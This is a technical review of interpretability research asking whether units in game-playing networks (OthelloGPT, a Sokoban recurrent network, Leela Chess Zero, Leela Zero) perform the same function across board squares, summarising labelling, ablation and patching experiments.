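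The number of clusters also has to be chosen. Spectral clustering requires it in advance, and Filan used between 8 and 32 in the tests of importance and coherence. With 12 clusters, an OthelloGPT layer would average 171 neurons per cluster, enough to mix many families together. Cao and colleagues choose the number of patch groups by silhouette score, which is high when items are much closer to their own group than to the next nearest. Lange and colleagues use the number found by their search for the highest Q, which was rarely more than six for a layer of 64 neurons.

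Clusters are easier to check in Othello because the rules of the game imply how many there should be and how large. If the network has complete families, there should be 48 of them, or 12 if rotations and reflections count as copies, and the size of each should match the number of places where its template fits. To test this, one could link every pair of neurons whose aligned similarity exceeds some threshold, without fixing the number of groups in advance, and compare the resulting groups with the predicted families.

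Trying 225 shifts for each pair also makes chance matches more likely. Some shift will always line up at least one of the three conditions, so even two unrelated three-square detectors have an aligned similarity of at least 0.33. If their squares were random, about 2% of pairs would match on two conditions and roughly one in 16,000 on all three. A layer of 2,048 neurons contains 2.1 million pairs, so if every neuron were a detector of this kind, chance alone would produce about 130 perfect matches. A complete family with one neuron at each of 32 places would produce 496 perfect matches.

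One could estimate how many matches are due to chance by shuffling the names of the 64 squares, using the same shuffle for every neuron, and repeating the whole procedure many times. Neurons that share squares would still share them, but the shuffle would destroy the rows, columns and diagonals. If the families depend on the layout of the board, most of the matches should disappear. Filan's test instead shuffles the weights, so it checks for any cluster structure.

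OthelloGPT's 60 move detectors would match perfectly even after the shuffle, because a shift can move any single square onto any other. It would be best to leave them out of the count.

### Hand-written networks as a known answer

Before trusting such a method on OthelloGPT, researchers would want to try it on a network whose neuron families they already know. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (Garrido Merchán, 2026) provides some candidates. In it, a language model wrote every weight of ten game-playing networks from the rules, without training. Two play Othello, one on a 4-by-4 board and one on the full board.

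Their main building block is a neuron that checks whether *k* conditions hold at once. If each condition *x* is 1 when true and 0 when false, the neuron computes

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + … + x_k − (k − 1)),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With the three conditions of L5N1393, it computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), which is 1 if all three hold and 0 otherwise. The networks give each candidate move its own set of indicators, so the same checks recur from move to move with different input weights. That is a family of copies by design.

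The 4-by-4 network is the better test case. It has 139,361 parameters and plays perfectly from each of the 53,651 reachable unfinished board states. A 4-by-4 board has 56 usable flanking patterns, counted in the same way as for the full board, and they are made from 16 templates. If the network has a separate neuron for each pattern, alignment should recover 16 families with one to six members each.

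The network also contains 2,537 exception neurons, each of which recognises one complete board where the general conditions would choose the wrong move. These are extreme examples of local rules. Each depends on the whole board, so it cannot be shifted to another position. A good method should find the families and leave out the exceptions, and anyone can check the result against the stated design.

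The hand-written network would still be a much easier test than OthelloGPT. It receives the board directly, its weights follow exact formulas, and there is no reason for it to contain backups. A method that failed on it would be useless, but success would not show that the method works on a trained network. Researchers could make the test harder by encoding the squares as overlapping directions in a longer vector, adding noise to the weights and duplicating some of the neurons.

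Other language models built 4-by-4 Othello networks from the same instructions. These networks also play perfectly but differ internally. Claude Opus 5's network has 128,590 parameters and 2,474 exceptions. A method that detects repeated functions should find mostly the same families of flanking detectors in both networks, if both use one neuron per pattern. Garrido Merchán had the networks built to measure how much a language model can program by hand, and nobody seems to have used them to test a clustering method yet.

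## Whether Othello neurons do what their labels say

Matching labels show that two neurons do the same job only if the labels are right. Researchers usually label a neuron by watching when it fires or by reading its weights, and neither method shows what the network would lose without it. To find out, they have to change the neuron's activation and check whether the network's predictions change as the label implies. Two projects have done this for many of OthelloGPT's neurons, with different results. The labels were fairly accurate for neurons that detect legal moves, but not for neurons that seemed to flip captured discs.

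### Turning a neuron's activity into a rule

Singh and colleagues label each neuron with its own decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions in which each route ends in a prediction of the neuron's activation. The questions draw on 320 facts: whether each square is mine, yours or empty (192 facts), which square the last move filled (64) and which squares it flipped (64). The researchers trained each tree on 6,000 games, with at most four questions on any route.

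Singh and colleagues turned a tree into a rule by dividing its end points into high and low activations. Each route to a high activation gives a list of conditions, and the neuron should fire if the board meets every condition on at least one list. The rule is therefore an OR of ANDs, where one AND might be "C0 is empty, D1 is yours and E2 is mine", with columns numbered from 0. A researcher can then enter a pattern and get back the neurons whose rules it satisfies.

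In layer 5, the trees predicted more than 70% of the variation in activation (R² above 0.7) for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Trees also predicted activation better than a weighted sum of a few of the same facts, as expected if the neurons respond to combinations of facts.

The other 1,135 neurons may still follow rules. A flanking pattern with *n* opposing discs has *n* + 2 conditions, so four questions are enough only for patterns with one or two opposing discs, which are 596 of the 1,036 patterns. Four questions can also be too few for a neuron that detects either of two short lines to the same square. If the square is empty and the first line has its opposing disc but not the disc that closes it, the tree has already used three questions, and checking the second line takes two more.

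Labels based on the board would also miss a lot if the network kept a second version of the board. Singh and colleagues checked for one by removing the directions that their probes used after layer 5 and training new probes on what remained. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which is no better than picking one of the three states at random. The network seems to have only one linear representation of the board available to the neurons at that point.

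### Replacing and removing the labelled neurons

In their broadest test, Singh and colleagues substituted the tree's prediction for the activation of every neuron with an R² above 0.7, in several whole layers at once. They left out the last layer, which simple rules describe poorly. The network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they instead set the same neurons to zero or to their average activation, accuracy dropped sharply, most of all in layers 5 and 6. The trees therefore preserve most of what the network uses from these neurons.

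This test changes many neurons together, so it can't show whether each one supports the move in its label. Singh and colleagues therefore ran a finer test on each of the 60 playable squares. For each square, they chose two three-square patterns that make a move there legal, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column, at equal distances from the centre. They randomly made one the target and the other the control, then zeroed every neuron whose rule matched the target. They compared boards that had the target pattern but not the control with boards that had the control but not the target.

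| Effect on the move | All 60 squares, target | All 60 squares, control | 48 outer squares, target | 48 outer squares, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop in logit | 1.61 | 0.72 | 1.85 | 0.68 |
| Average drop in probability (percentage points) | 5.7 | 3.1 | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| Falls below 10% of its original probability | 28.7% of boards | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Falls below 5% | 19.1% | 6.2% | 23.9% | 4.0% |
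| Falls below 1% | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.76% |

On the strictest measure, excluding the squares around the centre, the ablation almost eliminated the move on 7.7% of the target boards, compared with 0.76% of the control boards. This tenfold difference is good evidence that the labels identify neurons that matter for a particular line, not just a particular square.

Still, even at the loosest of the three thresholds, the move keeps more than a tenth of its probability on about two thirds of the target boards. Singh and colleagues conclude that other mechanisms also contribute to the prediction. Part of the explanation may simply be that they excluded boards with the control pattern but not those where a third or fourth line made the move legal, as in the earlier ablations of pattern neurons.

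The network may also be able to pick legal moves without relying directly on the labelled neurons. In one experiment, the project on flipping neurons removed the outputs of layers 1 to 6 from the residual stream just before the last MLP, keeping only what the last attention layer had already read from them. The top-ranked move was still illegal only 0.061% of the time, compared with 0.007% in the intact network. So a neuron in layer 5 can detect exactly what its label describes even if its direct contribution to the scores isn't essential.

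The finer test helps answer the question of reuse mainly because it covers the whole board. On average, it finds working detectors for short lines at squares far apart, as there would have to be if the detectors were copies of one another. But the average could include squares where the test found no effect, and the direction of the tested lines depends on the square's location. The test also compares effects on moves, not the neurons themselves.

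Neurons with the same label may also write different things, because a tree predicts when a neuron fires but not what it writes. Singh and colleagues examined the four neurons whose firing best matched "G2 was flipped". Two write that G2 is now "yours", as expected, while the other two do different jobs involving G2. Grouping neurons by these labels would put all four together.

### The squares next to the centre

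The averages give a rough idea of how much less well the finer test worked at the 12 squares around the centre, where Singh and colleagues suspect more shared behaviour. If every square counts equally, the average drop in logit at these 12 squares was about 0.64 on the target boards and 0.89 on the control boards. Removing the neurons for one line seems to have harmed the other line at least as much. (These numbers are approximate. The same calculation gives an impossible negative share for the 1% threshold, so the two sets of averages must differ in some other way as well.)

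This suggests that neurons are shared between two lines that lead to the same square, although the labels may just be less accurate near the centre. The experiment measures the probability of the same move on both the target and control boards, so it can't show whether a neuron that helps the model predict that C2 is legal also does so for C3. To test for sharing across squares, one would remove the neurons labelled for C2 and measure the effect on moves to C3.

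### Neurons that seem to flip discs

The other project studied an earlier stage of the computation, in which the network computes who owns each disc. One example is L1N1411, the neuron that seems to respond to moves on F5, G6 and H7 when they capture a line of discs ending at C2. At step 19 of one game, the attention part of layer 1 marks D3 as "mine", although the latest move captured it. The MLP then marks D3 as flipped and "yours", mainly because of L1N1411.

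Columns start at 0 here too, so these squares lie on the long diagonal through the centre. The three moves capture two, three and four discs, always including those on D3 and E4. L1N1411 is a small shared unit that can serve all three moves because each changes D3 and E4 in the same way.

The project then tried to explain flipping in general with neurons of this type, using its rules for the end square, direction and length of a captured line. Each rule describes the same line of squares as a flanking pattern, but one move later, so 960 of the rules can occur in a game. Matching a neuron to a rule requires a difference of at least 0.17 in average activation. This threshold comes from OthelloGPT's activation function, which dips to about −0.17 before it rises, so a difference of this size suggests that the neuron goes from slightly negative to positive.

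For each move, the test identified the rules that applied, kept the neurons that matched them and set all other neurons in the layer to their average. If the matched neurons do the flipping, the layer should still change its representation of the same squares as in the intact network. The baseline set every neuron in the layer to its average. Keeping the matched neurons did no better than the baseline, except in later layers, where so many neurons matched that much of the layer was left unchanged.

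The project's author had expected a good result. A single neuron had appeared to cause the flip in two randomly chosen cases, and the test worked for the L1N1411 example. The author regards the failure as mild evidence against the view that individual neurons implement interpretable rules, but notes that the test covered only one type of rule. The code may also have had a bug, since the author thoroughly checked only the L1N1411 example.

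### Attention heads that copy colours

The same project had more success with attention. Most heads in OthelloGPT attend mainly to earlier moves by one of the two players. A head that attends to the current player's moves can copy "mine" as "mine", but a head that attends to the opponent's moves has to turn "mine" into "yours", because the point of view changes with the turn. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (He, Ge and colleagues, 2024) found a similar division in a smaller model of full-board Othello. In the case it traced, one head retrieved colours from the current player's moves and another from the opponent's.

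The heads give more weight to recent moves and copy a disc's colour most strongly from moves that flipped it. The result is roughly the disc's colour after its last flip. This can also correct the network's earlier mistakes. In the game with L1N1411, the network had the wrong owner for D3 at step 18, but at step 19 the heads recovered the right colour from step 16, when D3 flipped.

To measure how much colour-copying explains, the author rebuilt the output of each attention layer from little more than the directions for "mine", "yours" and "flipped". Across 64,000 games, the rebuilt output matched the real one on who owned an occupied square 81.8% of the time, and up to 97% for some combinations of layer, step and square. With the "flipped" directions alone, the match was 76.8%. The author therefore considers colour-copying only a rough approximation of what attention does.

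The heads in the first four layers also divide up the board, and each copies colours mainly for its own region. This falls between a shared unit and a family of copies. Each head computes one attention pattern over the earlier moves and uses it for every square in its region, but different weights carry the colours of D3 and D4, and other regions have other heads. The heads may divide the board because each can pass on only 64 numbers, while recording who owns each of the 64 squares and whether it was recently flipped would take 128.

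### Why the two tests disagree

Labels that are correct but incomplete can pass Singh and colleagues' test and fail the flipping test. Singh and colleagues removed the labelled neurons and left the rest of the network running, whereas the flipping test kept the labelled neurons and disabled the rest of the layer. Suppose that ten neurons each push a square a tenth of the way from "mine" to "yours", and that three of them have correct labels. Removing those three would noticeably weaken the flip, but keeping only those three would not flip the disc.

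Loose matching may have made the problem worse. Players can't capture a long line in the first few moves of a game, so a neuron that only tracks the stage of the game could fire more on average when a long capture occurs. The test would then keep that neuron even though it doesn't compute which discs flip. The test could also disable neurons that matter but don't fit the three-part form of the rules, such as L1N421.

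The network may instead use flipping rules but spread each one over many neurons. He and colleagues traced how their smaller model registered a flipped disc in one game, using dictionary features, which are directions that often combine the outputs of many neurons. Three features from the first attention layer, for three consecutive moves along one line, together activated an MLP feature for the middle disc having changed owner. This works as a logical AND, and it needn't correspond to any single neuron. Other features are labeled "move to c1 that flips the disc to its right" and "move to a4 that flips the disc above". These could belong to a family, but He and colleagues limit their claims to the inputs they examined and leave feature families to future work.

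The way OthelloGPT represents the board also makes it likely that no label fully describes what a neuron does. Lee and colleagues' compressed probe represents the 64 squares in 52 dimensions, so a neuron that reads one square may pick up a little information about others. Some information about whether moves are legal isn't tied to a particular square. Cao and colleagues ran OthelloGPT on games that contained illegal moves and trained one probe to separate legal from illegal moves wherever they occurred. The probe was accurate, but they did not investigate which neurons supply this information.

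All of this makes the negative result hard to interpret. It is evidence against the claim that a few neurons with simple labels are enough to flip a disc, but such neurons may still help. The positive result is more reliable because it has a matched control and covers every playable square. Labels for legal-move detectors in layers 5 and 6 are therefore a reasonable basis for searching for copies, but labels for flipping neurons still need to be checked individually.

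### Do circuits for different squares resemble one another?

Othello on a 6-by-6 board is easier to study in detail, and in several models of it, parts of circuits appear at more than one square. Zhang labelled the units of sparse substitutes for a six-layer model's MLPs, and of sparse autoencoders, which rewrite the residual stream as a combination of a few active units. Decision trees described 58.1% of the MLP units in the first layer almost perfectly (F1 above 0.99), but only 1.8% in the last. Zhang attributes the lower scores of Singh and colleagues to single neurons that mix several functions. That may be right, but the comparison is uneven because Zhang's trees could use up to ten tests on some 700 facts and only had to predict whether a unit was on or off.

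Zhang then changed the activations of labelled units in one game. Some autoencoder units stay active until a player moves to a particular square. Switching off the unit for square 16 (of squares 0 to 35) at step 8 cut the probability of a move there from 9.53% to 0.02%, and switching off the unit for square 22 cut it from 8.33% to 0.01%. Two units with the same kind of label thus had the same effect, but each, like OthelloGPT's move detectors, deals with a single square.

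In another experiment, Zhang switched off all the units labelled as detecting an opposing disc on a given square, and measured the total probability of moves that would become legal only if the disc were gone or had changed sides. It rose from 1.06% to 21.76% for square 14, from 19.98% to 34.06% for square 20 and from 1.49% to 4.86% for square 8. All three increases are in the direction we would expect if the labels are correct. The sizes of the increases varied a lot, but the three squares play different roles on the board, so this doesn't show that the units work differently. The starting value for square 20 is surprisingly high for moves that were illegal on the real board.

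A unit's label can be nearly perfect and still be a poor guide to the unit's effect. One unit Zhang examined had a decision tree with an F1 of 0.991, yet switching the unit off at one step raised the total probability of legal moves from 75.1% to 91.4%. Units with matching labels can also be backups rather than copies at different squares. For example, another unit, which fires when the board is nearly full, has 29 duplicates.

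A different researcher, also using sparse units, traced circuits in a three-layer model of 6-by-6 Othello with 600,000 parameters. For the corner A1, one unit detects that A1 is empty, A2 is "yours" and A3 is "mine". Another detects the mirror image of this pattern, on A1, B1 and C1. Both feed with about equal strength into a unit that fires whenever A1 is a legal move. The two units have matching connections as well as matching labels, much like the rotated families in InceptionV1.

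The researcher also found a unit that fires when A1 is legal but lowers A1's score, except before the game's final move. The circuits for other squares consistently contained similar units. This is the most direct sign in the Othello work that part of a circuit recurs from square to square, and it fits with the neurons in OthelloGPT's last layer that suppress legal moves. But the evidence comes from inspecting weights and activations. The researcher did not ablate the units or count how many squares have one.

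Othello models can process some squares differently from others. In an eight-layer model of 6-by-6 Othello, the same researcher found an attention head that attends specifically to the move D5 and outputs whether D5 is empty. More than half the variation in the head's output lay along the single direction for that square. The first layer had already computed which squares were empty, and the researcher could not explain why a later head was devoted almost entirely to D5.

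### An experiment that would settle the matter

A decisive experiment would have to test both the labels and the resemblance between neurons. It could start with L5N1393, whose diagonal pattern begins at C0, and the three counterparts of this pattern under the game's symmetries, then move on to shifted versions. For each version of the pattern, researchers would choose a candidate neuron by when it fires and what it writes.

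They would then collect boards on which this line is the only one that makes the move legal. Removing the candidate neuron should lower the move's probability on these boards, but not on boards where another line makes it legal. Activating the neuron on boards without the pattern should raise the probability. Because other neurons could compensate for the removed one and hide the effect, researchers should also remove all the neurons with the same label together.

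The final step would be a transplant. Researchers would write the input and output weights of L5N1393 in terms of squares, shift both to the new location, and replace the candidate with the resulting neuron. If the two neurons are copies, the transplant should restore most of the probability that the move lost, while transplanting a neuron with a different label should not. Researchers would first need to rebuild L5N1393 at C0 in the same way, because the probe directions miss part of its input weights. If the rebuilt neuron failed at C0, a failure elsewhere would not be evidence that the two neurons differ.

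If transplants worked between any two squares, the neurons would be copies of one another. If they worked only between symmetrical squares, the network would have adapted each detector to its surroundings. If they failed even between symmetrical squares, although the rebuilt neuron worked at C0, the neurons would have similar labels but different functions.

A sensible first experiment on flipping would use one disc and one rule, as also suggested in the flipping project. Researchers could set the whole layer to its average, then restore neurons one at a time, in order of their effect on that disc, until it flipped. If two or three neurons were enough, the earlier test probably failed because of its matching rule or a bug. If it took hundreds, the flipping would be distributed, so the search for copies would have to compare groups of neurons instead of individual ones. Nobody appears to have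 tried either experiment.

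## Whether units keep one function across squares in chess, Go and Sokoban networks

Many chess and Go networks, and a much-studied network for the puzzle game Sokoban, share the same weights across squares. Every unit in these networks runs on every square, so researchers can see what a unit does on other squares without transplanting anything. Whether a unit does the same job on every square remains an open question.

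It might not, because its input can reveal which square it is on. Suppose a network adds a learned vector **p**ₛ to its description **x**ₛ of square *s*. A neuron with weights **w** and bias *b* then computes

*f*(**w**·(**x**ₛ + **p**ₛ) + *b*) = *f*(**w**·**x**ₛ + (*b* + **w**·**p**ₛ)).

A neuron has the same weights on every square, but the term **w**·**p**ₛ gives it a separate bias for each one. If this term is strongly negative on 63 of a chessboard's 64 squares, the neuron can fire only on the remaining square, so its function is local to that square. The 64 vectors **p**ₛ can be linearly independent in a 1,024-dimensional residual stream, so a neuron could in principle set all 64 biases separately.

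The chess networks in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) also multiply each square's starting vector, number by number, by a second vector learned for that square. A neuron that took the result directly as input would in effect have different weights on each square. Monroe and Chalmers found that these changes improved their models slightly.

Convolutional networks usually have no such vectors, but they can detect the edge of the board. A filter that reaches past the edge reads zeros there, and later layers can pass this information inwards. In Leela Zero, an open-source Go network, each of the 40 blocks of layers passes information up to two points further, so information about the edge can reach the centre of the 19-by-19 board within about five blocks. In AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind system that Leela Zero copies, one input grid contained all ones when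 Black was to move and all zeros when White was. The ones differed from the zeros beyond the edge, so the network could detect the edge clearly only when Black was to move. To correct this, Leela Zero's designers added a second grid for White.

### Planned paths in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of how a convolutional recurrent network solves such levels. The network learned by trial and error on 900,000 levels, each a 10-by-10 grid with four boxes.

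The network has three layers with 32 channels each. A channel is a grid with one number per square, and the same 3-by-3 filters compute that number everywhere, so each channel corresponds to a single unit shared across squares. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels and found that many store the network's plan. They call these *path channels*. A high activation at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. If a box must move down twice and then right twice, a "down" channel is active on the first two squares of its route and a "right" channel on the next two.

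*Plan extension kernels* build these routes. A kernel is the 3-by-3 set of weights that connects one channel to another, or to itself. When a "right" channel is active on a square, a forward kernel adds activation one square to the right, where the box would be after the push. A backward kernel adds activation one square to the left, where the box would have come from. Other kernels pass activation from one direction's channel to another's, which lets the route turn. These have smaller weights, so routes tend to go straight until something blocks the way.

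To start a plan, filters that detect boxes and targets activate a few squares next to them. The kernels then extend the route forwards from the box and backwards from the target until the two parts meet. Walls produce negative activations, which the same kernels carry back along the route, erasing it so that an alternative can replace it. If the channels for two directions are active at the same square, they suppress each other and the stronger one remains.

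Taufeeque and colleagues tested the labels by editing channels on 10,000 moves to make the network take a different action.

| Channel group | Channels | What a high activation marks | Edits that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | A box will leave this square in the channel's direction | 86.3% |
| Player movement | 10 | The player will leave this square in the channel's direction | 53.2% |
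| Combined paths | 29 | Planned moves in two or more directions | not reported |
| Next action, on the player's square | 4 | The player's next move | 98.9% |
| Next action, on all squares | 4 | The player's next move | 99.7% |
| Objects | 8 | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the player | not reported |
| No label | 21 | Unknown | not reported |

The score for player movement is low partly because these channels matter only when the player isn't pushing a box, and the test also included box pushes. Earlier researchers used linear probes to find the plan, and edits based on those probes worked 82.5% of the time for boxes and 20.7% for the player.

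In another test, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the information that channels carried over from the previous step. Erasing it in the 59 path channels (the first three groups in the table) cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing it in 37 random path channels still cut the share by 41.3%, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels.

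All these results are averages over the grid, so they would be much the same even if a channel worked well in the middle and poorly along one side.

### Larger levels and unusual squares

Levels larger than the training levels provide a better test, because they contain positions that the network never encountered in training. The last part of the network, which chooses the move, has separate weights for each square of a 10-by-10 grid, so it can't run on larger levels. Earlier work had replaced this part, which has about 800,000 parameters, with a 135-parameter probe that predicts the next action with 77.9% accuracy. With this probe, the network could solve levels two to three times the area of its training levels.

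It still failed on some simple larger levels. It solved a zigzag level up to 15 by 15 squares but no further, and a level that requires backtracking at 20 by 20 but not at 30 by 30. On a 40-by-40 version, activations faded as the route grew, and the plan never got beyond 10 to 15 squares. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the kernels that maintain and update the plan by 1.2, the network solved the zigzag up to 25 by 25 and the backtracking level up to 40 by 40. (Their main text gives the factor for the largest level as 1.4, but their appendix gives 1.2 and shows the network stuck in a loop at 1.4.)

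This is good evidence that path channels have the same function at every square, though it comes from a few hand-built levels. A 40-by-40 grid has 1,600 squares, while the training levels had 100. If the channels depended on recognizing particular squares, there would be no reason to expect them to work on the rest. The failures also came from the length of the route rather than its location, since one factor for the whole grid fixed them.

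A few channels behave differently at certain squares. According to informal descriptions by Taufeeque and colleagues, one channel's activation rises steadily on the outer walls as the game goes on, apparently tracking time. A "box down" channel is also active in the upper right corner, and an otherwise unexplained channel seems to track time or expected reward on one square. The outer squares of every training level are walls, where no box can go, so the network can store other information there without disrupting a route.

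Most channels are also shifted, typically by one square up or to the left. The size and direction of the shift vary between channels, but each channel has the same shift across the whole grid, so it still has one function. Taufeeque and colleagues had to correct these shifts before comparing channels with the level, much as a search for copies in OthelloGPT would have to align neurons before comparing them.

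### Neurons and learned features in chess

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine that learns by playing against itself. It is a separate network from Leela Zero. It normally searches through possible continuations, but researchers usually study its neural network without the search. Recent versions are transformers that treat each of the 64 squares as a token. Because a transformer applies the same weights to every token, these versions have the same neurons on every square, just as OthelloGPT has the same neurons at every move.

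In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) replaced all the MLP and attention layers of one version with sparse substitutes. (They are a different team from the one that found OthelloGPT's pattern neurons.) Each substitute layer has 16,384 units, called features, of which only 30 are active on any square. They labelled some features by looking at the squares that activated them most, wrote a rule for each label, and measured each feature's precision and recall against its rule on up to 1,000 activations.

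| Label of the feature | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Own pawn | 100% | 100% |
| Opposing piece that an own pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| Square that an own bishop can reach (layer 8) | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| Square that an own knight can reach | 100% | 61.3% |
| Square of the same colour as the own king's square | 100% | 8.6% |
| Square where the opposing queen threatens mate in one | 67.0% | 10.0% |

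The pawn feature has the same function on every square in the sample, but this is the easiest case, because the input for each square already includes which piece is on it. Low recall, where a feature misses many squares that fit its rule, is harder to interpret. Lin and colleagues suggest that the network divides some concepts more finely than their rules do. Features that divide "knight-reachable square" by type of position could still work all over the board, while features that divide it by region would be local. Lin and colleagues don't report where on the board the missed squares are.

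The feature for square colour shows that a unit can use information about location and still keep one function across squares. The pieces on the board don't determine whether a square is light or dark, so the network needs the square's location to apply this rule.

Three chess players, with ratings from over 1000 to over 2100, also scored the consistency of each unit's activations from 1 to 5. The MLP features averaged 4.15 and the attention features 3.73, but the network's original MLP neurons averaged 2.05. So shared weights don't guarantee that a neuron has a single function. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons. The players did not rate whether a neuron's function changes from square to square, so a neuron with a low score might respond to the same mixture of features on every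 square.

Lin and colleagues also tested, in one chess position, what happens when a feature becomes active on a different square. White can give checkmate by capturing on h7 with the queen, because Black's rook on f7 does not defend that square. The feature for squares that an opposing rook defends is active on g7 but not on h7. When they copied its activation to h7, the probability of the mating move fell from 28.75% to 9.32%, as expected if the feature means the same thing on both squares. They also switched off the "own pawn" feature on g2, which raised the probability to 90.6%, while removing the pawn itself raised it to 91.7%.

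The network has copies of a feature in different layers, which don't share weights, although it doesn't need copies for different squares. Lin and colleagues found three attention features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, that pass on information about which squares a bishop controls. The features' output directions have cosine similarities of 0.82 to 0.97, compared with 0.17 for random pairs.

### Attention heads that follow the pieces

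Attention heads are some of the clearest examples of components that perform the same function on every square. Monroe and Chalmers report that most heads in their largest network match the way one type of piece moves. From any square, a knight head attends to the squares a knight's move away, even when no knights remain on the board. Other heads always attend to the opposing queen or to squares of the same colour.

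These heads follow the same rule on every square, but its effect changes near the edge of the board. A knight has eight moves from the centre and two from a corner. Because a head's attention weights add up to 1, a head that divided its attention equally among the squares a knight could reach would give each a weight of 1/8 from the centre and 1/2 from a corner.

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) lets attention patterns vary more from square to square. Its method, Geometric Attention Bias (GAB), compresses the whole board state into a short vector, uses that vector to mix learned templates, and adds the result to each head's attention scores. Each template has a separate number for each of the 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs of squares, so the pattern around c1 need not be a shifted copy of the pattern around c2. It would have to be one under a simpler method, the relative bias,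 which uses one number for each of the 225 possible displacements.

Small networks trained on games that Leela Chess Zero played against itself predicted the engine's move 58.5% of the time with GAB, 57.5% with relative biases and 56.6% with a learned vector for each square. GAB also adapts to the board state, and the network that used it was about 9% larger, so the improvement doesn't show that chess needs different rules on different squares.

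Monroe and colleagues also measured how similar attention patterns are across squares and across 30,000 board states in Maia-3, a version of Chessformer that predicts human moves. They compared GAB with ordinary attention scores, which depend on the contents of the squares.

| Average correlation | GAB | Ordinary attention scores |
|---|---|---|
| Same square, different board states | 0.770 | 0.230 |
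| Different squares, same board state | 0.005 | 0.816 |

The ordinary scores mostly pick out the same important pieces from every square. For GAB, Monroe and colleagues compared the patterns for different squares without first shifting them to line up, so the correlation of 0.005 doesn't show that a head does unrelated things on different squares. Even a perfect knight head attends to different squares from c3 than from f6. Only an aligned comparison could show whether GAB learned shifted copies, which its design doesn't require.

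Some attention heads change function with the stage of the game. In the version of Chessformer trained for playing strength, GAB makes the attention pattern of one late-layer head match many kinds of piece movement early in the game but mostly king moves near the end. The same weights can therefore have different functions in different board states, even if they work the same way on every square.

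Learned features can also depend on location. Monroe and colleagues trained sparse features on two middle layers of Maia-3 and described the first 20 in each. In the earlier layer, ten descriptions mention a particular part of the board, such as a corner, an edge or the king's starting square. Eight do not, and two features had no clear meaning. In the opening, one location-bound feature marks b3, b6, f3 or f6 when no pawn supports the square. Another marks either a rook in a corner or a possible move by a centre pawn. A feature that works anywhere on the board marks squares from which the player's knight could give check. The sample is small and the descriptions rest only on the strongest activations, but tied weights clearly allow local functions.

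A chess network can benefit from learning functions specific to certain squares, because pawns move in only one direction and start on a fixed row, and kings often castle to the same few squares. Other specialised functions are not about location. For example, *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) mentions a head in the smallest Maia-3 model that suppresses aimless knight moves.

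### Looking ahead in chess

Some of this work goes back to Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), who studied an earlier Leela Chess Zero transformer in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads among its 360 heads, about 22% in total. Monroe and Chalmers report a much higher share, a majority, for their own network, but they also counted king heads.

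Jenner and colleagues tested whether the network looks ahead. They collected 22,500 puzzles that it solved but a weaker network didn't. In one, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and a rook gives mate on h4. For each puzzle they made a slightly altered board with a different best move, and copied the network's activations on the altered board into its run on the original, one square and layer at a time. In layer 10, copying the activations on the square of the third move (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among squares unrelated to the first move, the third move or the alteration averaged 0.55.

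One attention head, L12H12, often carries information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. In 29.8% of the puzzles, this was the strongest of the head's 4,096 connections between squares. Removing that connection reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. The relevant squares vary from puzzle to puzzle, so the head performs the same function across many squares, though not in every puzzle.

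*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) continued this work with the same modified network, which takes only the current board state as input. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned priors can override the network's look-ahead. A component may therefore perform its labeled function without determining the final move.

### Ladders in Go

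Spatial generalization seems to help more in Go than in chess. A pawn on d4 is in a different situation from a pawn on e4, and simple chess programs play reasonably well with tables that give each piece a value for each square. Go has a larger board and only one kind of piece, and a group of stones anywhere on the board is captured when it has no liberties (adjacent empty points). Monroe and Chalmers add that distant pieces interact much more in chess, which makes it less suited to convolutional networks, whose filters are small.

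A 2023 study of Leela Zero examined ladders, a pattern that can appear almost anywhere on the board. In a ladder, the attacker threatens to capture with every move, and the defender has to keep extending. The stones form a diagonal staircase until they reach the edge, where the attacker captures the defender's stones. The defender escapes if one of their stones, called a ladder breaker, already lies in the path.

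The test used 50 pairs of boards that were identical except that one board in each pair had a ladder breaker. The ladder's starting point and the breaker's position varied between pairs. Leela Zero gave the move that continues the ladder a typical probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one. Copying activations from the board with the breaker into the run without it showed which channels were responsible for the difference.

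Copying just one of the 256 channels, number 118, in the first five layers changed 1,805 numbers and produced 79.9% of the breaker's effect on the log probability. The next most important channel produced 15.7%. Because the ladders and breakers were in different places, this is evidence that channel 118 has the same function across much of the board. However, its activations hardly changed when a stone was moved so that there was no longer a ladder, so it isn't a ladder detector.

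All the boards had ladders running from the upper right to the lower left. Preliminary work found a similar early channel with a large effect for each of the other three directions. As in InceptionV1, convolution repeats a detector only across positions, so the network had to learn a separate detector for each direction.

Leela Zero also uses the top edge of the board to store information about whether to pass, and some channels shift their contents down by a row to make room. Its final layers have separate weights for each point, so the same activation can have different effects in different places. Judging from those weights, activity in the third row from the bottom should also favour passing. In a test on four rotations of the same artificial board, which are equivalent under Go's rules, the rotation with promising moves in that row had two to three times the pass probability of the others.

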